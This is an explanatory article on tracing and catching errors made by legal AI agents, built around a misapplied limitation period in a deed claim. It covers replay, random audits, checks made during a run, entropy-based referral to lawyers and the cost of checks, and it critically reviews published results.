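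1. **Choose a parameter and an alternative.** Replace the stored 6 with 12 and leave everything else unchanged.
2. **List the dependent steps.** A forward query from the "6", as described earlier, finds them.
3. **Restore the inputs.** Load the deed, the payment schedule and the saved tool results as they stood during the run.
4. **Rerun only the dependent steps, in order.** Reuse the recorded results of all other steps, and block any action that would send or file something.
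5. **Compare the outputs.** The new run keeps ten instalments instead of five, and the total rises from £200,000 to £400,000.
6. **Repeat if necessary.** If a model carries out any of the rerun steps, run them several times with both the old and the new value.

The comparison shows that the claim depends on the limitation period, but it can't show which period is right, so a lawyer still has to check the deed against section 8.

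Replay can also help separate possible faults. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer service agents that reruns confirmed failures while changing the model, its instructions or its tools independently. When the system can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or "unknown". A law firm should give its investigators the same options. In the version with the faulty template, correcting the search alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tested only that change could wrongly conclude that the search was not at fault.

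### Cost and random variation

Restarting a run from many points takes a lot of computation. The coding study needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run. It could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs it tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. A legal database can likewise change between the original run and the replay, so the system has to save what each search returned.

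Changing one parameter takes much less computation, especially when later steps are simple calculations. In the deed example, a program can recalculate the total in a fraction of a second without redrafting the letter. If an agent has stored five positions, testing two alternatives for each takes ten recalculations.

The cost rises when a model makes the later decisions, because the same input can lead to different results. Take the employee dismissed after fourteen months, and suppose the agent asks why she was dismissed in 30% of replays with the stored rule "two years required". When the investigator adds the exception for whistleblowers, it asks in 60%. A single replay of each version would then have these possible results:

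| Result of one pair of replays | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent asks only with the exception | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Both replays give the same result | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% |
| The agent asks only without the exception | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |

More often than not, one pair would hide the benefit of the exception or even suggest that it does harm. With n replays of each version, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its random variation, is

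√(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n).

This is about 0.24 with eight replays of each version and 0.12 with 32, so eight would often be too few to detect the true difference of 0.30.

The PIVOT researchers had the same problem when they looked for the last point from which a failed travel plan could still succeed. They kept the first few steps of each plan and let a model finish the task. When the model had only one attempt at each point, the point they identified was within one step of the majority result in just 63% of cases.

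### When nobody has complained

Most of these methods begin with a run that someone knows has failed, and the seller's case may never reach that stage.

PIVOT's results suggest that a failure signal can matter a great deal. On shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.8% of the time with an ordinary agent program. With PIVOT, it succeeded 55.8% of the time when it had to judge its own work, and 98.3% when it received the benchmark's list of missed requirements, which did not include how to meet them. An agent checking the seller's letter would have no such list and could easily conclude that it had met every requirement.

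A firm could ask a model to search every log for mistakes, but it might get too many warnings. In the coding study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those warnings may have been right, since a successful run can contain a harmless error. Claude Opus 5.5 and the human expert, who labelled the runs from specially prepared pages, each flagged at most one run. Ten runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but a firm should test a model on correct work before relying on it to find mistakes.

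Random audits don't need a warning. The firm picks finished runs by lot, and a lawyer researches the main legal positions again from the client's file, without seeing the agent's answers. If a share q of runs contains a wrong position and the auditor catches a share d of these, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

If 5% of runs contain an error, auditing 50 runs has a 92% chance of finding at least one error if the auditor catches every error, and a 72% chance if the auditor catches half. An audit can therefore reveal that a problem exists, but it misses most of the errors. If 1,000 letters contain 50 errors, a perfect audit of 50 letters finds two or three on average. After finding an error, the firm can search its records for other letters that relied on the same legal position.

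Replay can help the lawyer spend more time on the files where a mistake would matter most. Software can try plausible alternatives for each stored position, such as the limitation periods for other types of claim, and rank the positions by how much the result changes.

| Limitation period tried | Seller with ten instalments | Seller with the last five only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £80,000 | £80,000 |
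| 6 years (stored) | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| 12 years | £400,000 | £200,000 |

A longer period would double the first seller's claim and leave the second's unchanged, so the first file deserves attention sooner. Reviewers can rank the files this way without waiting for a complaint or deciding which period is correct.

The method requires someone to supply the alternatives. Limitation periods are easy to list, but the method will miss an exception that nobody has thought of. It also works only on positions that the agent stored. If the agent never considered whether the employee was a whistleblower, there is no value to change, and a random audit is more likely to find the omission.

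## Checks that can stop the error during the run

An investigation after a complaint can explain the seller's letter, but by then the seller may have settled for £150,000. A check during the run could stop the agent from storing the six-year period, or at least from acting on it, but it needs something to compare the period with. The checks between agents in *The Hallucination Snowball* used a list of correct figures, which a legal agent doesn't have. It can instead compare the six-year rule with the client's documents or the results of a second search, or work out what would happen under a different rule.

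The table lists five checks in the order they would take effect. No published experiment appears to have tested all five together on legal work.

| Check | What goes in | What it compares | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the rule before storing it | The rule, its source passage and the client's documents | Each condition in the passage with a page in the client's file | The agent doesn't store the rule and searches again |
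| Pass the source with the value | The value, its passage, scope and conditions | The rule's scope with the case in front of the next step | The next step doesn't run, and the value goes back |
| Search again independently | The legal question and the client's documents, without the first answer | The two answers and their sources | The agent compares both passages with the file or asks a lawyer |
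| Try a rival rule | The stored value and plausible alternatives | The result under each rule | The agent has to settle the point before it continues |
| Ask a lawyer | The rule, its source, any missing evidence and its effect on the result | The rule with the file and the lawyer's own knowledge | The action doesn't go ahead |

### Before the agent stores a rule

In the deed run, the agent retrieves section 5 and proposes to store a limitation period of six years. Section 5 covers actions "founded on simple contract", so the check looks for a page showing that this contract is a simple contract. Instead, it finds a signature page showing that the contract is a deed. The agent then rejects section 5, searches for the limitation period for a deed and should find section 8.

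The check works only because it uses the client's file. Checking just whether section 5 exists and is in force would miss the wrong period.

Even with the file, the check can miss an exception that lies outside the retrieved passage. In the unfair dismissal example, if the passage stopped before the exception for whistleblowers, the check would compare the employee's fourteen months with the two-year rule and confirm that the rule bars her claim. The check also can't use facts missing from the file.

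In LawThinker, the Chinese legal agent built by Yang and colleagues, the surrounding software pauses the agent after every retrieval and starts a checking module. One of the module's tools fetches the official text of a cited provision, another assesses whether the provision fits the facts, and others check criminal charges, court procedure and document format. The agent can't skip this check, but it can disregard the outcome when it decides whether to keep the retrieved result, revise its reasoning or search again.

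The checking module runs on the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. Yang and colleagues argue that the separate instructions keep it from inheriting the agent's assumptions, but instructions can't supply legal knowledge that the model lacks. The tool that compares law with facts works through the four elements of a crime in Chinese legal theory. Those elements don't apply to a limitation question about a contract, so a version for the deed would need its own list of conditions.

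The main test used 508 simulated legal situations of six types, from answering a member of the public to running a criminal trial. LawThinker and the other agents in the table all ran on the same model, Qwen3-32B. The others include ReAct, described earlier, and Search-o1, which searches when its reasoning reaches a gap. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Model answering directly | ReAct | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
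|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal consultation | 47.4 | 46.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| Format of a complaint | 71.4 | 50.1 | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of a defence | 30.8 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Provisions cited in civil judgments | 17.3 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Provisions cited in criminal judgments | 33.9 | 34.5 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker improved on the model answering directly by 24% overall, from about 49 points to 61 averaged across the six types of situation. Much of the gain came from document format, where the other agents had the same search tools but apparently not LawThinker's format checker. On citing the right provisions, the measure closest to the deed problem, LawThinker beat Search-o1 by only two points in civil cases and one in criminal cases. Removing the checking module lowered performance in all six types, so the module did help.

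*LexAgentHallu* later compared LawThinker and ReAct on five models by counting the runs with at least one error, and the results were less favourable.

| Model | Any error, ReAct | Any error, LawThinker | Process error, ReAct | Process error, LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 91.1% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
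| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% | 95.6% | 73.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% | 93.1% |

LawThinker didn't lower the overall rate with any model, and it lowered the rate of process errors only with GPT-5.4. Although these rates don't show it, the average run under LawThinker contained slightly fewer kinds of substantive legal error with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but slightly more with the three Qwen models.

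This test did not isolate the effect of checking after each retrieval. In the set-up *LexAgentHallu* describes, LawThinker used its checking tools in a second pass over the answer, while ReAct could call the same tools at any point. LawThinker also ran with its memory removed. The judging model looked for errors anywhere in the trajectory, so a run could count as faulty even if a check had found the error and the agent had corrected it.

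### When the value moves to the next step

Suppose the agent passes on "six years, for an action founded on simple contract, section 5" instead of "6". The filter that selects the instalments also reads the payment schedule, which is part of a deed, so it has the information to detect the mismatch and can stop before it drops any instalments. A program can reject a value without a source, but recognising that a deed is not a simple contract takes a model or a person.

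This check is most useful when the first step is right but a later step would otherwise drop a condition. In the asbestos example, if the agent had passed on the alternative starting date along with the three-year period, the search could have kept files where the client learned of the illness later. The English non-compete clause is even easier to catch, because a program can compare "England" in the stored record with "California" in the new matter.

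Including the source may not be enough, because agents can overlook evidence in their own input, as they did in the failures Wang and colleagues traced. The agent handling the next step should have to record why the rule covers the case before it proceeds. It can still miss the mismatch if it receives the list of instalments without the deed.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a system called CHARM that automates part of this comparison. It monitors an agent that answers questions in five stages. One component tests whether each stage's output follows from the passages that the agent retrieved at the start. Another looks for shifts in meaning between stages, and a third looks for unexplained rises in the model's confidence. Each produces a score between 0 and 1, and CHARM stops the run when

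0.4 × source mismatch + 0.4 × shift in meaning + 0.2 × rise in confidence ≥ 0.55.

No single score can stop the run, because the largest weight is 0.4. After stopping the run, CHARM searches again, has a separate agent verify the claim, or returns to an earlier stage.

In the deed run, the seller's agent used the wrong section, but "six years" does follow from section 5, and the later steps stay on the subject. CHARM would probably let the run continue, because it measures whether the agent has departed from its evidence.

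### How CHARM's 82.1% was measured

Mishra reports that CHARM reduced the propagation of errors by 82.1%. The calculation uses E, the share of runs with a planted error that end in a wrong final answer:

reduction = 1 − E(with CHARM) / E(without CHARM).

The 82.1% is therefore a relative fall in wrong answers and doesn't measure how many steps an error persisted. The paper doesn't publish the error rates with and without CHARM. If 90% of the runs had ended wrongly without it, about 16% would have done so with it, and if 40% had, about 7% would. CHARM detected 89.4% of the planted errors by the stage after they appeared and repaired 91.3% of those it detected. Multiplying these rates gives about 82%, so the 82.1% is at least consistent with them.

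The test used GPT-4o and 1,500 runs with planted errors, mostly on general-knowledge questions that require several searches. Mishra reports a reduction of 18.5% for SelfCheckGPT, which checks only the final answer, but gives no repair rate for it and doesn't explain how flagging an answer could have made it correct. As in *The Hallucination Snowball*, the comparison may reflect the ability to make repairs as much as the timing of the check.

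Some of the planted errors were also easier to find than the deed error. The experiment simulated a bad retrieval by replacing only the top-ranked document with a false one. CHARM also compares later stages with a summary of the top three documents, so the other two could expose the false one. By contrast, a search about an unsecured contract debt might return three accurate documents about simple contracts. When Mishra added three false documents that closely resembled the right one, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

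CHARM also flagged 38 of 50 runs that had failed without a planted error. In the other 12, the mistake appeared only when the agent wrote its final answer. This small test didn't measure repairs. The experiments included no legal texts, and Mishra recommends recalibrating the thresholds for each field.

### Searching again without the first answer

A second search can find section 8 if it starts from the contract itself. The system could give another agent the contract and ask how long the seller has to sue under it. If this agent answers twelve years, which conflicts with the first answer, the system can check sections 5 and 8 against the signature page. It should not settle the conflict by majority vote, because five searches based on the word "unsecured" could outnumber one based on the deed.

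The second agent shouldn't see the first answer, because it might adopt a wrong one, as some models did in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. In Mishra's CHARM, the verifying agent uses a different model and a separate reference library, and it doesn't see the main agent's notes. But it still receives the claim it has to verify. If the claim is "section 5 allows six years", the agent could truthfully confirm it without checking whether section 5 applies to this seller. It is safer to ask the open question of how long this seller has to sue.

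A second opinion from another company's model could easily repeat the error, because different models can share a weakness. Huang and colleagues, for example, found a preference for new law in all nine models in their main test. A second search also can't find a provision that is missing from both indexes.

### Why ten matching answers prove little

Asking the same model the same question several times is simpler than searching again, and many systems treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. A common measure is entropy:

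H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers that give answer k. If seven answers say six years and three say twelve, H is about 0.88. If all ten agree, H is zero.

Suppose the agent searches once, retrieves section 5 and answers ten times from that passage. All ten answers will probably be six years, so H will be zero and will give the system no reason to stop. If the agent had retrieved section 8 instead, all ten would probably be twelve years, and H would again be zero. The agreement shows that the passage is clear, but not whether it applies. Generating a hundred answers would not help. Repeating the search with the same query would not help either, because it would normally return the same section.

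*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the same limit in SelfCheckGPT, which can detect arbitrary inventions but misses errors that a model makes consistently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment in which Tan and colleagues tested a detector that grouped 15 answers to each question by meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the detector scored 0.88 for errors that varied between answers and 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time.

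Better reasoning may make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on maths and multiple-choice questions with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one multiple-choice benchmark, the probability rose from 59% to 77%. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so majority voting didn't become less useful overall. The questions involved no retrieval, and a shared retrieved passage would be another cause of matching answers.

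A model's training can have the same effect as a shared passage. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes general-knowledge questions for which the retrieved passages were insufficient. When the model could also use what it had learned in training, its three answers were almost identical, with an agreement score of about 0.976 out of 1. A system that relied on agreement would have accepted answers that it should have checked further.

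### Trying a rival rule before the letter goes out

Before the seller's agent drafts the letter, software can also use the replay method described earlier. A twelve-year period would double the claim, so the agent has to settle which period applies before it continues. The second seller's claim would be the same under either period, so that letter can go ahead.

A firm could keep a list of alternative limitation periods and require a further check whenever using one would change the value of the claim by more than, for example, 10%. For a yes-or-no question, the alternative is the opposite answer. If the agent has recorded that the dismissed employee isn't eligible, the software can assume that she is. This restores an entire unfair dismissal claim, which gives the agent a reason to look for exceptions to the two-year rule.

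Like any replay, the test misses alternatives nobody has listed, and another fault can hide the effect of the rule. The faulty template described earlier would cut the twelve years back to six, so the limitation period would wrongly appear not to matter. Logging the period each calculation actually used would reveal this fault.

### When to ask a lawyer

A solicitor who notices the mistake after sending the letter can usually send a corrected one. But if the seller accepts £150,000 to settle everything, it can no longer claim the rest of the debt. The system should therefore require a lawyer's approval before either action. For the settlement, the approval screen should show that the £140,000 floor, which the agent may have calculated months earlier, depends on a six-year limitation period.

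For the deed, the lawyer needs to see the text of section 5, the signature page and the value of the excluded instalments, and to be asked directly whether the document is a simple contract. This check can still fail if the lawyer answers incorrectly, or if the agent closed a line of inquiry without storing a position for the system to submit for review.

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* tests a system that refers doubtful cases to lawyers. In American litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents but can withhold privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. A client can lose the privilege if a document is released by mistake, and the opponent will still know what the document contains.

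In the simulation, a GPT-4o agent classified documents from a synthetic collection of 5,000 that two lawyers had labelled. It produced ten classifications for each document, and the system sent the document to a lawyer if the entropy of those classifications exceeded a threshold.

| System | Privileged documents wrongly released | Documents sent to lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 0% |
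| Threshold of 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| Lawyers alone | 0.4% | 100% |

At the middle threshold, wrongful releases fell by 61%. Some of this would have happened even if the system had chosen documents at random, because lawyers make fewer mistakes. Sending a random 23.7% to lawyers would have left about

0.763 × 8.3% + 0.237 × 0.4% ≈ 6.4%

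of privileged documents wrongly released. The measured figure was half that, so the system was better than chance at choosing documents. But 3.2% is still 39% of the original rate. Many of the remaining errors were probably documents on which the ten classifications agreed.

The deed error would fall into that group because all ten answers from section 5 would match. A legal agent should therefore also refer a decision to a lawyer when a rival rule would substantially change the result or when the next action can't be undone.

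The exact figures are unreliable because the documents were synthetic and the paper does not report how often the two lawyers agreed on the labels. The improvement may not come entirely from referring documents to lawyers, since the system also checked the agent's plan, reasoning steps and actions, and the researchers did not test these layers separately.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a recall of 0.74 for the agent working alone. If this is the share of privileged documents it identified, it missed 26% of them, far more than 8.3%. With two labels and ten answers, entropy thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 would select the same documents, because a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an eight-to-two split has 0.72. A third label, for documents that were neither privileged nor ready for release, could explain both discrepancies, but the paper doesn't describe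 one.

The paper also estimates that the middle threshold saves 76% of lawyers' hours, assuming that difficult documents take no longer to read than easy ones. The risk was 3.2%, eight times the 0.4% with lawyers alone, although the paper describes it as comparable to full manual review.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

When errors are uncommon, most of a check's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags an error-free run. CHARM flagged 5.3% of error-free runs. Suppose 5% of a firm's runs contain an error and CHARM catches 89.4% of these. In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 45 of the 50 faulty runs and 50 of the 950 error-free ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Checking every stored rule separately makes a false alarm more likely. If a run has ten correct rules and each independent check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

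False alarms take up lawyers' time and can make them less careful. In the discovery simulation, the middle threshold lowered wrongful releases by 5.1 percentage points but sent 23.7% of documents to lawyers. At most about one in five of these referrals (5.1 / 23.7) could have prevented a wrongful release, and only if every document had been privileged, so the true share was probably much lower. A lawyer who keeps finding that the agent was right may start to approve its suggestions without reading closely. The simulation did not measure this, and a study with practising lawyers was left for later.

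If lawyers read less carefully when they have more to review, flagging more legal positions can lead them to catch fewer errors. Suppose one system flags 10% of positions, including 60% of the wrong ones, and a lawyer with time to read them catches 90% of the flagged errors. That stops 54% of all errors. A second system flags 40% of positions, including 90% of the wrong ones, but the lawyer skims them and catches only half of the flagged errors. That stops 45%. A firm could measure its lawyers' attention by planting a few known errors among the flagged positions.

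The proposed design for legal discovery shows the lawyer the agent's reasoning and suggested classifications alongside the document. Given the results of Irons and colleagues, it would be safer to show the source first and the agent's reasoning only on request.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

The checks vary widely in the time and computation they need. CHARM's monitoring added about a fifth of a second per stage, while its separate verifying agent doubled the computation. The discovery system took 14 seconds per document when it ran its calculations in parallel and about five minutes in sequence. Five minutes matters little for one letter about a £400,000 debt, but at that speed 5,000 documents would take more than two weeks.

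A lawyer's time usually costs more. A simple estimate of what a check is worth is

value = p × d × E − c.

Here p is the chance that the legal position is wrong, d is the chance that this check catches an error earlier checks missed, E is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose p is 5%, d is 80% and a lawyer's check costs £100. If a mistake would cost the client £200,000, the check prevents an expected loss of £8,000 and is worth making. If a mistake would cost £2,000, the check prevents an expected loss of £80, which is less than the check costs.

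The rival-rule test gives a rough value for E. E should include the full loss when an action can't be undone, and less when someone is likely to notice and correct the mistake later. d depends on how much a new check differs from the earlier ones, as the overlapping catches in Singh and Pawar's experiment showed. After a check has compared section 5 with the deed, comparing the same pages again adds little, but a search for exceptions might find something new.

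For the seller's claim, software could require a source and test rival limitation periods for every stored rule with little effort. The agent would search again only for rules that could change the result substantially. A lawyer would then review the unresolved points and any action the client couldn't reverse. If a firm can make only one more check, it should check a rule that removed part of the claim.

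p is the hardest number to estimate because hidden errors are rarely discovered. A firm could start with a guess and replace it with the error rate from random audits of its own files.
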